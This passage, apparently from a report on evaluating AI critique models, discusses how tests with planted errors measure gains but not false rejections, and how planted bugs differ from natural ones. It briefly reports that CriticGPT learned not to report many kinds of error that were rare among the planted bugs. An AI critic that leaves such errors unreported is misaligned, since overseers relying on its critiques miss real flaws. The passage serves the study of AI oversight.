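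Planted errors provide such a reference, but a test that contains only flawed responses measures only $G$, the gain in errors caught. In Saunders and colleagues' test with hidden flaws, $G$ was 18 points. If 20% of ordinary responses were flawed and $G$ were the same for them, critiques would improve accuracy only if $L$, the increase in the share of sound responses wrongly rejected, were below 4.5 points. To measure $L$, the test must also include sound responses, some of them with a convincing but false critique.

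Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in their study, which labellers had already caught once. CriticGPT also learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic can therefore do well on planted errors and still miss common natural ones, so the test set should also include responses with natural errors that experts have verified.
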